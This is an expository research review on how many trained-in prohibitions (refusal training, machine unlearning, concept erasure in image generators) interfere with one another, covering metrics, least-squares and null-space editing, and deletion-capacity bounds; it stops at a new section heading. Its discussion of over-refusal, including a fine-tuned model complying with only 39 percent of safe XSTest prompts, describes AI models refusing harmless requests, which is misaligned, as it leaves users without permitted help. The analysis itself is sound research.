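# Interference when many prohibitions are trained into one model at once

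## Prohibitions in a model's weights and what it means for them to interfere

Companies that build generative AI models train them not to produce certain things, such as instructions for making a bomb or images of a particular actress. Each such rule is a prohibition, and the one thing it should suppress is its target. A developer can enforce a prohibition from outside the model, with a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anthropic describes such classifiers in the 2026 system card for its Fable 5.1 model and expects them to keep blocking some benign uses. The alternative is to train the prohibition into the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output.

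Unlike a screening program, a trained prohibition changes the model's weights. The next prohibition may well change the same weights again, so prohibitions can disturb one another. The harm from a hundred of them may therefore exceed the sum of the harms each would cause alone. This excess is called interference.

### Refused requests, unlearned texts, erased pictures

Refusal training is the most familiar of the methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it then produces its own answers, and a scoring model rewards the good ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety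 score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer therefore earns nothing however helpful it is, while a general answer to a risky question can still earn something. A prohibition in such a model often covers detailed answers about a subject rather than the whole subject.

A small experiment illustrates the older kind of prohibition. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the open language model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, each containing a harmful request, a refusal and a reason for the refusal. The model then refused to explain how to blow up a house or a balloon. The training had changed its response to a kind of request, identified partly by its wording, and did not target its knowledge of explosives.

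Unlearning does aim at the knowledge. Suppose a newspaper wants its articles out of a language model; The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The exact remedy would be to train the model again from the beginning without them, at enormous cost. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define unlearning by reference to that retrained model. Call the data to be forgotten the forget set, and let p* be the output distribution of a model that never saw it. Unlearning then looks for

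p_u = arg min D(p, p*),

the distribution p_u that lies closest to p* among all those the chosen method can reach, where D is some measure of distance between distributions.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each next word of a text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this adjustment on the forget set, so the articles become improbable. Much other text may become improbable too, so developers usually add a second term to the training objective: L = L_forget + λ·L_retain. The retain set is the data on which the model should behave as before, and λ sets how strongly training protects that behavior. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended only to suppress its expression, and they report mounting evidence that many of the methods intended for removal only suppress in practice. They also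 count training a model to answer "I don't know" as a form of unlearning, so little separates unlearning from refusal training.

Concept erasure does for an image generator what refusal training and unlearning do for a chatbot. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses Van Gogh's style, cars and the actress Emma Watson's face as examples. Once "car" is erased, a prompt for a car no longer produces one, but unrelated prompts still produce normal pictures. Erasure starts from a concept rather than a list of training data, so nobody has to find the photographs from which the model learned what a car looks like. Many methods redirect the target to an anchor, a harmless replacement such as "a person" for a named celebrity.

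### Where the prompt enters the picture

Most erasure experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It begins with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns each word of the prompt (strictly each token, a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. At every step, cross-attention layers then let each patch of the unfinished picture draw on those embeddings. The layer computes

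Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where the queries Q = f·W_Q come from the picture's current features f, and the keys K = c·W_K and values V = c·W_V come from the embeddings c. The product QKᵀ scores how well each patch matches each word. Dividing by √d, with d the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. Each patch receives the words' values in those shares. Keys decide where a word acts; values decide what it contributes.

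Many erasure methods edit W_K and W_V because the text affects the image through these matrices. Each layer uses the same two matrices for the entire vocabulary, so matrices edited to erase "Van Gogh" also multiply the embedding of every other word. This is the simplest reason to expect prohibitions to interfere with each other.

The encoder adds a complication because it mixes the words of a prompt before they reach the layers. In *MACE*, an erasure method that later studies often use for comparison, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker. The model still drew a puppy, so changing how a model processes a concept's name does not guarantee that the concept is gone.

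### Measuring success and damage

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) measure whether a prohibition removed its target and what else it removed, using a classifier that names the style or object in a picture. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images, from prompts that contain a target, in which the classifier does not detect that target. Retention accuracy is the share of images, from prompts for other concepts, in which the classifier detects what the prompt asked for. To check one erased style, they generate forty images in that style, five for each of eight objects. They report retention separately for the target's own domain (other styles, if the target is a style) and for a different domain (objects).

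Lu and colleagues call the same pair efficacy and specificity, and add generality, the requirement that synonyms should not bring the target back. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) call the pair erasing ability and retaining ability in *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts.

The tables also often report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and CLIP score. FID compares a batch of generated images with a batch of reference images, and a lower score means the two batches are more alike. CLIP score uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to measure how well an image fits a text. A higher CLIP score is better for permitted prompts but worse for prompts that name a target.

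FID is a poor measure of the damage erasure does to a model. Lu and colleagues found no consistent trend in FID after erasure, and their own model, with four terms for explicit content erased, scored 13.42, slightly better than the original's 14.04. When Wei and colleagues erased objects with a method called Unified Concept Editing, FID improved more, from 42.85 to 34.64, but the model's accuracy in drawing objects similar to the target fell from 94.5 to 86.0 percent.

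The main damage from refusal training is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. A common test for this is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Kim and Kim's model complied with only 39 percent of the safe prompts. It complied with 2 percent of a separate collection of harmful requests, which is an excellent result, though a model that refused everything would score better. Over-refusal and safety can improve together, as OpenAI reports they did from GPT-5.6 Sol to the later GPT-6 Astra. But so much else changes between generations that comparing them tells us little about the harm done by adding a prohibition.

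### All at once or one after another

Lee and colleagues imagine a parent who asks a company to remove violent images, and an artist who later asks it to remove her paintings. The company can use joint or sequential training. In joint training, it returns to the original weights and imposes every prohibition so far in a single optimisation. In sequential training, which papers often call "continual", it starts from the weights produced by the previous request and trains only on the new target.

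Joint training takes more compute because each new request means redoing all the old ones. Sequential training takes less, but the objective for the artist's paintings contains nothing about violence or the damage that the first round did. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, joint training preserved permitted concepts much better than sequential training did. According to Lu and colleagues, sequential fine-tuning tends to overwrite what came earlier, and simultaneous fine-tuning creates conflicts between the concepts. They call only the second problem "interference". It is more useful to apply the word to both and to say each time which kind of training produced it.

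### The excess over the sum

Take a fixed test of permitted abilities, say retention accuracy on a hundred objects that nobody has prohibited. Let C(S) be the number of points that a model loses on this test when a developer imposes the set of prohibitions S. The interference in S is

I(S) = C(S) − Σ C({s}),

where the sum runs over every prohibition s in S, each imposed alone on a fresh copy of the original model.

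Suppose ten prohibitions each lower a model's score by one point when trained alone. If training all ten together lowers it by 25 points, the interference is 25 − 10 = 15 points. If the combined loss is 10 points, there is no interference, only accumulation of the separate losses. Interference can also be negative when prohibitions cause the same damage. For example, two cartoon characters may have the same neighbours, so that erasing either one spoils the same third character. Adding the separate losses then counts that damage twice, although it occurs only once when both are erased.

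A test with few prohibitions can miss interference that becomes serious with many. If the 15 points came entirely from clashes between pairs of prohibitions, and every pair contributed equally, each of the 45 pairs in a set of ten would contribute a third of a point. Three prohibitions form three pairs, so they would produce one point of interference, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. A hundred form 4,950 pairs, which would produce 1,650 points, far above the scale's maximum of 100. Real damage may not grow this way, but an experiment on three prohibitions cannot rule it out.

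Prohibitions can also weaken one another while permitted content stays intact. A target that a model suppresses well when it is the only target may appear in the output when it is one of many. Mutual weakening is the success rate on a target alone minus the success rate on the same target when it is trained with others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) tabulates the erasure of Snoopy alone, then with Mickey Mouse, then with SpongeBob as well. It reports CLIP scores for Snoopy prompts instead of success rates, and a lower score means less Snoopy. With negative prompting, which steers the model away from named things during image generation and involves no training, the score was 23.66 with Snoopy alone erased and 24.29 with all three characters erased, a slight weakening.

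Erasing more targets sometimes makes the erasure of each one more effective. With an older fine-tuning method called Concept Ablation, the score for Snoopy in the same comparison fell from 25.38 to 24.26 to 23.94 as targets were added, meaning he was erased somewhat more thoroughly. Presumably erasing one cartoon character removes a little of the others.

Interference and mutual weakening belong in the same report because a method can score well on one by doing badly on the other. Lu and colleagues point out that several competing methods preserve permitted celebrities largely because they fail to erase the prohibited ones.

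Some papers use "interference" for a quantity inside the network. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tracks how much successive edits disturb the value projections (the W_V step) as 100 celebrities are erased one after another. This measure is informative about mechanism but misleading about harm. At the end of the sequence, Unified Concept Editing disturbs the projections for unrelated prompts slightly less than the paper's own method does, yet it produces far worse images. Defining C(S) by what the model can still do avoids this problem.

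### Cases that test the definition

A single prohibition can do a lot of harm. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives the example of erasing "horse", which degrades concepts entangled with horses and still lets horses appear when a prompt mentions only a jockey, a saddle or a racetrack. Wei and colleagues measured the harm to neighbouring concepts. They used MACE to erase everyday objects, each in its own copy of the model, and then tested other objects. Accuracy fell from 94.4 to 91.6 percent on randomly chosen objects and from 94.5 to 79.4 percent on objects similar to the target. This is collateral damage rather than interference as defined here, because C(S) equals the sum when the set has one member. If someone erases twenty objects and the model gets worse at similar ones, the cause may be only the combined collateral damage of twenty separate erasures.

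A larger forget set also does not mean more prohibitions. Unlearning all three hundred pages of a novel will probably have larger side effects than unlearning ten pages in a separate copy of the model, but the target is still one novel. The formal definition of unlearning treats the forget set as a single body of data, so it does not specify how to count targets. Researchers have to decide what one target is before running the experiment. If they treat each chapter as a target, the same training run counts as having interference between chapters. A workable rule is to count as one target whatever a person could sensibly ask to have removed on its own.

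The effects of stronger training can closely resemble interference. Lu and colleagues erased the same hundred celebrities several times, in one series adjusting only the value matrices and varying the number of training steps. After one step, a detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 15.39 percent of their images and the permitted celebrities in 82.37 percent. After fifty steps the figures were 0.77 and 38.65 percent, so recognition of the permitted celebrities fell by almost 44 points with no targets added. Kim and Kim greatly reduced over-refusal without changing the list of forbidden requests. When they deleted the stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") from the 256 safety examples and kept the reasons, compliance with safe XSTest prompts rose from 39 to 71 percent. If a developer trains harder or words the examples differently whenever the list of prohibitions grows,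 the result can't reliably show what effect the longer list had.

The limited range of a score can also distort measurements of interference. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion fails to draw the right celebrity from a short description in 96.0 percent of the images that Wei and colleagues tested. A benchmark that counts these failures as successful erasures leaves only four points for any effect to show, so mutual weakening would be almost impossible to detect. C(S) has the same problem. Suppose ten prohibitions, each trained separately, lower the score by 20 points each on a test where the original model scores 90. The separate losses add up to 200, but the model can lose at most 90, so the formula returns −110 even if the model loses every point. This looks like strong cooperation but is an artefact of the scale.

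A milder version of the artefact appears well above the floor. If each of ten prohibitions independently spoils one permitted picture in ten, about 35 percent of the pictures remain unspoiled under all ten. The combined loss is therefore about 65 points, whereas adding the separate losses gives 100. Because of this bias, a positive figure for interference is stronger evidence than it seems, and a figure near zero is weak evidence of independence when the separate losses are large.

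The last awkward case is a model ruined by erasure. After Lee and colleagues erased twelve concepts in sequence, the model could no longer generate meaningful pictures. Unlearning accuracy stayed high throughout because meaningless pictures don't contain the erased concepts, so testing only the targets would make the erasure look successful. Lu and colleagues guard against this by combining success on targets and accuracy on permitted celebrities in a harmonic mean, which drops to zero when either does. The mean reveals a collapse but not which component fell, so both components are worth reporting beside it.

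### What a clean experiment needs

The formula requires a measurement of each prohibition alone, which published tables seldom include. In the comparison by Upman and colleagues, the FID under Concept Ablation for Pikachu, who was not erased, rises from 29.68 with Snoopy erased to 39.63 with Mickey also erased and 51.20 with SpongeBob added. If FID itself is the measure of damage, the interference in the step to 39.63 depends on the FID with only Mickey erased. If that were 5, there would be about 5 points of interference, and if it were 30, roughly the same as for Snoopy, there would be about minus 20. Snoopy was the only character erased alone, so the interference can't be calculated. *ActErase* (2026), which redirects activity inside the network without training, reports that FID and CLIP scores worsen as the number of erased objects goes from one to three, five and ten, but they would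 also worsen if the damage from each erasure simply added up.

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) comes closer to measuring interference. With MACE, accuracy in the object domain drops from 92.87 to 79.87 percent when the number of erased objects goes from ten to twenty, and to 81.25 percent when ten celebrities are erased along with the original ten objects. The paper calls the effect of the celebrities interference across domains, and it is surprising that erasing faces would lower object accuracy by 11.6 points. But erasing the ten celebrities alone might lower it by the same amount, and a run that did so would have shown whether the drop depends on erasing both sets together.

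A clean experiment trains each prohibition alone, all of them jointly, and all of them in sequence, starting from the same original model and using the same tests and the same amount of data per prohibition. Training steps are harder to match. If ten prohibitions are trained jointly for the number of steps that one needs, each may get only a tenth of the training, and would then be weaker for that reason rather than because of interference. Training them for ten times as many steps gives the weights ten times as long to drift from the original model. A further control, a single prohibition trained for the same number of steps as the ten, allows the effect of long training to be subtracted. The sequential runs also need to be repeated in several orders, because the last prohibition has had nothing trained after it.

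Researchers can hold the rest of the training fixed even for large language models. Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with its successor in two models with the same architecture, training recipe and amount of safety training. They varied the kind of prohibition, but the same design would work for varying the number of prohibitions.

Lee and colleagues have come closest for image generators. They erased concepts jointly, in sequence and each on its own. To rule out the number of training steps as an explanation, they also stopped training on each request once unlearning accuracy reached 99 percent and compared joint and sequential runs at about equal totals, for example 2,100 steps each after six concepts. The sequential model still moved much farther from the original weights, while the jointly trained models moved about as far as models with a single concept erased. However,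 the comparison with the single-concept models covers only distance between weights. It doesn't include how much each erasure alone harmed permitted pictures, which is needed to calculate the sum in the formula.

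## Capacity: how many constraints one set of weights can satisfy

One explanation for interference is that the weights run out of room. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each prohibition puts a constraint on the weights, and so does each concept that has to stay as it was.
2. A given set of weights can satisfy only a limited number of independent constraints exactly.
3. Beyond that number, a new prohibition must spoil something, either a retained concept or another prohibition.
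4. The hundredth prohibition can therefore do damage that it would not do on its own.

The capacity of a set of weights is the number of constraints it can satisfy at once. For edits to a single linear layer, linear algebra nearly proves that this number is limited. It is much less clear whether the argument carries over to a whole image generator or chatbot.

### Erasure as a least-squares problem

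The argument is easiest to follow in Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which erases concepts with a formula instead of by training. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues rewrite the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The recipe is the same for both, so W can stand for either. Let cᵢ be the embedding of the i-th target, aᵢ the embedding of its anchor, and rⱼ the embedding of the j-th concept in the retain set. For the artist Kelly McKernan, for example, the anchor is the word "art". UCE picks the W that minimises

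Σᵢ ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·aᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W·rⱼ − W_old·rⱼ‖²,

where W_old is the original matrix and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. The first sum is the erasure error. It is zero when the new matrix turns "Kelly McKernan" into exactly what the old one made of "art". The second sum is the preservation error, which is zero when every retained concept comes out as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

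W = W_old·(Σᵢ aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ)·(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

A computer can calculate this in under a minute. An earlier method, TIME, penalised every change to the matrix equally. UCE penalises changes to a list of concepts, which makes it easy to see which concepts compete with each other.

Suppose each embedding has d numbers. A matrix can map d linearly independent embeddings (none of them a weighted sum of the others) to any outputs. Every other embedding is a weighted sum of those d, so its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs. If the embeddings of the targets and the retained concepts are all independent, which is possible only when there are at most d in total, some matrix brings both errors to zero. With more than d, usually no matrix does, and UCE spreads the error over all the targets and retained concepts.

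Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, argue that the preservation error builds up with the number of targets, and in an appendix they prove a lower bound for it. Write Δ for the change W − W_old, and stack the targets, anchors and retained embeddings as the columns of matrices C₁, A and C₀. The preservation error is then ‖ΔC₀‖², and

‖ΔC₀‖² ≥ α²·s²·t²·k²·‖C₀‖² / ‖M‖², with M = αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ + λI.

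α and β set the relative weights of erasure and preservation, and the small term λI ensures that M is invertible. The factor s is the least amount by which W_old stretches any input. The factor t is the smallest non-zero stretch of (A − C₁)C₁ᵀ, a matrix that depends on how far the targets are from their anchors. The constant k reflects how much the retained embeddings share directions with the targets. If every factor is above zero, some damage to the retained concepts is certain.

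This result is too weak to support the argument. M contains the targets, so a longer erase set enlarges the denominator and may lower the guaranteed minimum instead of raising it. Also, k can be zero when every target is perpendicular to every retained concept, in which case UCE disturbs none of the retained concepts.

A simpler argument also predicts growth, but only in the sum of the two errors. Each new target adds a term that is never negative to the quantity UCE minimises, so the smallest attainable total cannot fall. How fast it rises depends on the targets. Two nearly identical targets with the same anchor can share one change, so together they add less than twice the error of one. If their anchors lie on opposite sides of them, the best compromise leaves W almost unchanged, which protects the retained concepts but erases neither target. Erasing several concepts by least squares can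 therefore cause interference, let targets share a change, or weaken each erasure, depending on which concepts the developer chooses.

The total number of constraints does not determine when a model starts to fail. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 artists in every test, erasing some and preserving the rest, and their model held up at 100 erasures but not at 500. The total was the same in both cases, but at 500 erasures more of the constraints required the output to change.

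### Editing in the null space

Li and colleagues avoid the compromise by requiring the preservation error to be exactly zero. They borrow the idea from AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts in language models. The null space of C₀ consists of every row vector v for which v·C₀ = 0, so adding such a vector to a row of W does nothing to the retained concepts. To find these vectors, Li and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to C₀C₀ᵀ, which sorts the directions of the embedding space by how strongly the retained concepts occupy them. The directions with a singular value of zero are free. If the columns of U are those directions, P = UUᵀ projects any update onto them, and the method then minimises

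‖(W_old + ΔP)C₁ − W_old·A‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

The first term is the erasure error again, and the second keeps the update small. There is no preservation term because (ΔP)C₀ is zero for any Δ.

The number of free directions is

dim = d − rank(C₀),

where the rank is the number of linearly independent retained embeddings. This creates a dilemma. A short retain set leaves plenty of room, but it guarantees nothing about concepts that are not on it. A long and varied one protects more and can leave no room to erase anything.

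If embeddings have only three numbers, each row of W also has three and produces one number of the output. An update δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) to a row changes that output number by δ·x for an embedding x. If two retained concepts are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), preserving them requires δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0, which leaves δ₃ free. Another retained concept at (0.6, 0.8, 0) adds no new constraint because it is a weighted sum of the first two. But one at (0.6, 0, 0.8) requires 0.8·δ₃ = 0, so the row cannot change at all.

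In the earlier example with two retained concepts, only the third direction is free. A target at (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) has length 1 but a component of only 0.14 in that direction. If erasing the target means shifting its output by 1, the shortest update with no protected concepts is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), which also has length 1. With the two concepts protected, 0.14·δ₃ must equal 1, so the update is (0, 0, 7.14), about seven times as long. The protected concepts do not move, but an unlisted concept at (0, 0.8, 0.6) moves by 4.3, more than four times as far as the target. The unprotected update would have moved it by 0.64.

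Now add a second target at (0.7, −0.7, 0.14), whose output has to shift by −1. Setting δ₃ = −7.14 would achieve this, but the first target needs δ₃ = 7.14. Since δ₃ is the only free number, it can't produce both shifts. Each prohibition alone does no damage to the retained concepts, so any damage from imposing both is interference.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embeddings have 768 dimensions, so retaining 700 independent concepts would leave 68 free directions, and retaining 768 would leave none. The hundreds of rows in W don't add free directions, since every row faces the same constraints. If f directions are free, a target that points in a random direction has on average f/768 of its squared length in them. The length of the target's component in the free directions would fall to 0.14 of its total length when about 753 directions were taken and 15 were left. Real targets probably reach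 that point with fewer retained concepts. Snoopy's embedding, for example, presumably lies near those of other cartoon animals, so protecting them removes the directions most useful for erasing Snoopy.

When the null space is too small, AlphaEdit also treats directions with small but non-zero singular values as free, so the retained concepts move a little. Li and colleagues measured this effect by erasing Van Gogh's style and computing FID between pictures of four other styles before and after the edit. The plain null-space method averaged 50.43 and UCE averaged 44.46, so the null-space method disturbed the other styles more, even though it was designed to preserve them perfectly. Only one style was erased, so a crowded retain set can cause this problem even without a long list of prohibitions.

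Their main remedy is to shorten the retain set. They calculate how far an unprotected erasure would move each concept in the set and drop those that would move less than average. They also hold the embeddings of the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt exactly fixed, because both are used in generating every image. Fixing these two embeddings lowered the average FID to 48.17, and adding the filter lowered it to 38.02. Adding slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts, varied along the directions to which W responds least, lowered it further to 29.35.

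The filter may work less well with many targets because its threshold is relative to the average disturbance. If a hundred erasures would disturb every concept more, the average would rise too, and the filter would drop some concepts that face more disturbance than those it kept when there was a single target.

### How often an exact edit exists

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, counted how often an exact edit was possible in a much simpler kind of model, a knowledge-graph embedding. This model represents each entity as a vector and scores possible facts, such as "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist". Asked for Curie's occupation, it ranks all entities by score. If "chemist" ranks too low, an edit can move it into the top ten by changing its vector. But the same vector is used to score "chemist" in every other occupation query,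 so "chemist" may also rise for Einstein and push a correct answer out of his top ten. An exact edit raises the score of "chemist" for Curie and leaves it unchanged in all the protected occupation queries, each of which adds a constraint.

Such an edit has to pass two tests. The first is the rank formula again: the protected queries must leave at least one direction free. The second is that a free direction must point at least partly the right way. Let g be the direction that raises the desired score fastest and Πg its projection onto the free directions. Lai and colleagues define

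E = ‖Πg‖ / ‖g‖,

which lies between 0 and 1. An update of length B can raise the score by at most B·‖g‖·E, so the required length grows as 1/E. In the three-number example E was 0.14, hence the factor of seven.

The experiment used vectors of 256 numbers and a standard collection of facts. Of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, 15 had no free directions left. The average over all 16 was 1.125, so the remaining relation must have had 18 free directions.

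Over all relations, Lai and colleagues tested 11,339 possible edits to a model called DistMult. Of these, 6,410 had no free direction. Another 4,738, or 96 percent of the rest, had free directions, but none that pointed even partly towards the target. Only 191 edits, or 1.68 percent, passed both tests, and the share for a second model, ComplEx, was 1.64 percent. Every edit that passed worked without measurable damage. Counting free directions alone therefore greatly overestimates how many edits a model has room for.

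Larger vectors did not reliably help. In DistMult models with 128, 256 and 512 numbers per vector, the share of edits with no free direction fell from 59.6 to 55.6 and then 41.3 percent. The share that passed both tests fell from 11.3 to 4.8 percent and then rose to 6.9 percent, because the extra free directions were more often useless for the target.

These figures are only an analogy for image generators and chatbots, because the models tested are small and their scores are linear in the edited vector. Lai and colleagues also made each edit on its own, so their experiment shows how quickly protected facts fill a linear space, but not what a second edit would add.

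### One layer and the whole network

The limit of 768 comes from a layer's input. Editing every cross-attention layer does not raise it, because they all receive the same text embeddings and therefore have the same constraints. Developers can also train the weights in the text encoder and those that process the unfinished picture. These weights receive other inputs, and nonlinear steps separate them from the final image. The rank formula does not measure how many prohibitions they could hold, so it does not give the capacity of the whole network.

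The argument also assumes that preservation has to be exact, which few users would insist on. The preservation error measures changes in keys and values, and a small change there may not visibly alter a picture. In the knowledge-graph experiments, tolerating a little error let many more edits succeed. Lai and colleagues tried protecting only the 32 directions, out of 256, that the constraints occupied most strongly. In a sample of 1,000 DistMult edits, 32.8 percent then succeeded without displacing any protected answer, compared with 1.4 percent under full protection and 23.0 percent under none. The average number of displaced answers was 1.2 with partial protection and 14.9 without protection.

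Protecting more directions than this made the results worse. With 240 of the 256 directions protected, the average number of displaced answers rose to 2.5, and the share of edits that reached the top ten fell from 91 to 59 percent. The average update also became much longer. This matches the three-number example, where forcing the edit into a poorly placed direction spared the listed concepts but strongly affected an unlisted one.

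*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also protects selectively, in an image generator. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into many narrower features, to find those most active for a forbidden concept such as nudity. Shi and colleagues subtract these features and check which harmless ones change most. Then they remove from the erasing direction whatever it shares with those few harmless features, and subtract only what is left. A nudity detector's count on a standard set of prompts fell from 646 to 5, while the CLIP score for ordinary captions was 31.33, against 31.34 for the original model. A short list of things to protect can evidently be enough if it is well chosen. But the method changes the model's internal state during generation, not its weights, and Shi and colleagues used it on one kind of content at a time, so it doesn't show how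 many such edits a matrix could hold.

### A limit on linear edits, and a nonlinear way around it

Protecting a well-chosen list of concepts still leaves concepts outside the list open to damage. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) analyse this damage in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*. Let X be the matrix of a prompt's embeddings, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V the changes to the key and value matrices. Their first theorem bounds the change in a cross-attention layer's output by a weighted sum of ‖ΔW_K·X‖ and ‖ΔW_V·X‖. Erasing a target requires these norms to be large for prompts that mention it, but they must be small for other prompts to guarantee that the outputs for those prompts change little.

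How small can they be? Lee, Lim and colleagues model the embeddings of the remaining concepts as a mixture of clouds. Cloud r has its centre at μᵣ, contains a share πᵣ of the concepts and spreads equally in all directions with variance σᵣ². Their second theorem gives, for either matrix,

average of ‖ΔW·X‖² = C·‖ΔW‖² + Σᵣ πᵣ·‖ΔW·μᵣ‖², with C = Σᵣ πᵣσᵣ².

A null-space edit can remove the second term by protecting the centres of the clouds. The first term depends only on the size of the update and remains whenever the clouds have any width. Tightly constrained edits make it larger because they need longer updates. If a target has 0.14 of its length in the free directions, the update must be about seven times as long, which makes the first term about fifty times as large. An edit that shows no damage on the retain set could therefore do nearly all its harm on other inputs.

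The formula also suggests that many prohibitions would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects if their updates point in similar directions. Suppose a developer computes N updates of equal size separately and adds them. If they are all perpendicular to one another, ‖ΔW‖² is N times that of one update, which equals the sum of their separate values. If they all point the same way, it is N² times that of one update.

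Lee, Lim and colleagues conclude that linear edits "may not" preserve the remaining concepts. They are right to be cautious, because their first theorem gives an upper bound, and the actual change can be far below it. Modeling the embeddings as clouds is also a strong assumption. If real embeddings vary mainly in a few directions, an update can avoid those directions and do less harm than the first term implies.

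Their solution is to make the update depend on the prompt. They replace ΔW·X with ΔW·X·f(X), where f(X) should be close to zero unless the prompt contains the target. If f were exactly one for the target and zero for everything else, other concepts would not change at all, however large ΔW was. The edit is no longer linear, so the rank formula doesn't apply.

The residual attention gate is a module trained to approximate a perfect switch, which its designers acknowledge is out of reach. It first relates the tokens of a prompt to one another, because "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" share a token and erasing the first should leave the second alone. It then gives each token a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the update gets through. Every target has its own gate and its own small update. With several targets, each token receives only the update whose gate has the highest value,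 so updates never combine on one token. *GLoCE*, a later method from *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025), applies a similar gate to the image embeddings, so it can remove a target from one region of a picture and leave the rest.

With gates, the difficulty becomes recognizing which prompts each prohibition covers. Suppose each of a hundred gates wrongly opened for one harmless prompt in a thousand, independently of the others. About 9.5 percent of harmless prompts would then open at least one gate. That would affect many harmless prompts, but it would not be interference, because the combined rate is no higher than the 10 percent obtained by adding the separate rates.

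Nonlinear methods also have limits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfectly removing a concept A from a stored representation X leaves at most H(X|A) of the information, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. That bound concerns one concept in stored data and is unrelated to how many edits a matrix can hold.

### Deletion capacity in machine unlearning

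Research on unlearning has a formal concept, deletion capacity, that sounds like what is missing here. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) defines it as the largest number of training examples an algorithm can unlearn before its excess error on new data passes a chosen limit α. The unlearned model must be statistically hard to distinguish from one trained the same way without those examples.

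*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) gives an algorithm for convex (bowl-shaped) losses that can unlearn on the order of n/d^(1/4) of n training examples, where d is the number of model parameters. Differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training to hide every example in advance, guarantees only about n/√d. For a million parameters, ignoring constants, the algorithm can unlearn one example in 32, compared with one in a thousand for differential privacy. With both methods, the share of data that can be unlearned shrinks as the model grows, which would be worrying for models with billions of parameters.

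The dependence on size is avoidable. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, showed that a simple procedure can delete a constant fraction of the data, on the order of n√α examples, regardless of the number of parameters. The procedure continues training the trained model on the remaining data, then adds a little noise to the result. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, later found an error in the analysis, but their corrected bound still allows a constant fraction to be deleted.

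Regehr and colleagues also come close to settling how the cost grows. If an adversary may choose which m of the n examples to delete, the best achievable excess error is, up to factors that do not depend on m or n,

1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample. In the second term, ε sets how distinguishable the unlearned model may be from one that never saw the deleted data. Unless ε is large compared with d, the exponential factor is close to one, and no method beats retraining from scratch. The square arises because deleting m of n points can shift their average by an amount proportional to m/n, and the loss grows with the square of that shift.

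In this case, the penalty is proven to grow faster than the number of deletions. Ten separate deletions of 1 percent of the data, each from a fresh copy of the model, would each have a penalty of 0.0001, for a total of 0.001. Deleting all 10 percent from one model has a penalty of 0.01, ten times that total.

This result does not establish a law for prohibitions. The proofs require a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have, and the bounds count examples rather than prohibitions. Retraining from scratch incurs the same quadratic penalty, so the penalty comes from having less data to learn from. Conflicts between many edits to one matrix are a different problem, since they can arise even when no data are missing.

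The theory also measures error on the full original distribution, including the material the developer wanted the model to forget. If a developer deletes every Van Gogh from the training data, the theory counts the model's worse performance on Van Gogh as error, even though that was the goal. Interference concerns accuracy on permitted concepts, which could be much easier or much harder to retain than these bounds suggest.

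The promising result about constant fractions also depends on the deleted examples resembling the rest. Allouah and colleagues show that when they don't, the same procedure can fail to delete even a single example within its computing budget. They propose a more robust training method that restores the constant fraction, but the model must be trained this way before the first deletion request arrives. Prohibitions often target unusual material, such as one artist's work or instructions for a weapon, so most of them may fall into the unfavourable case.

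## Overlap between forbidden and permitted content

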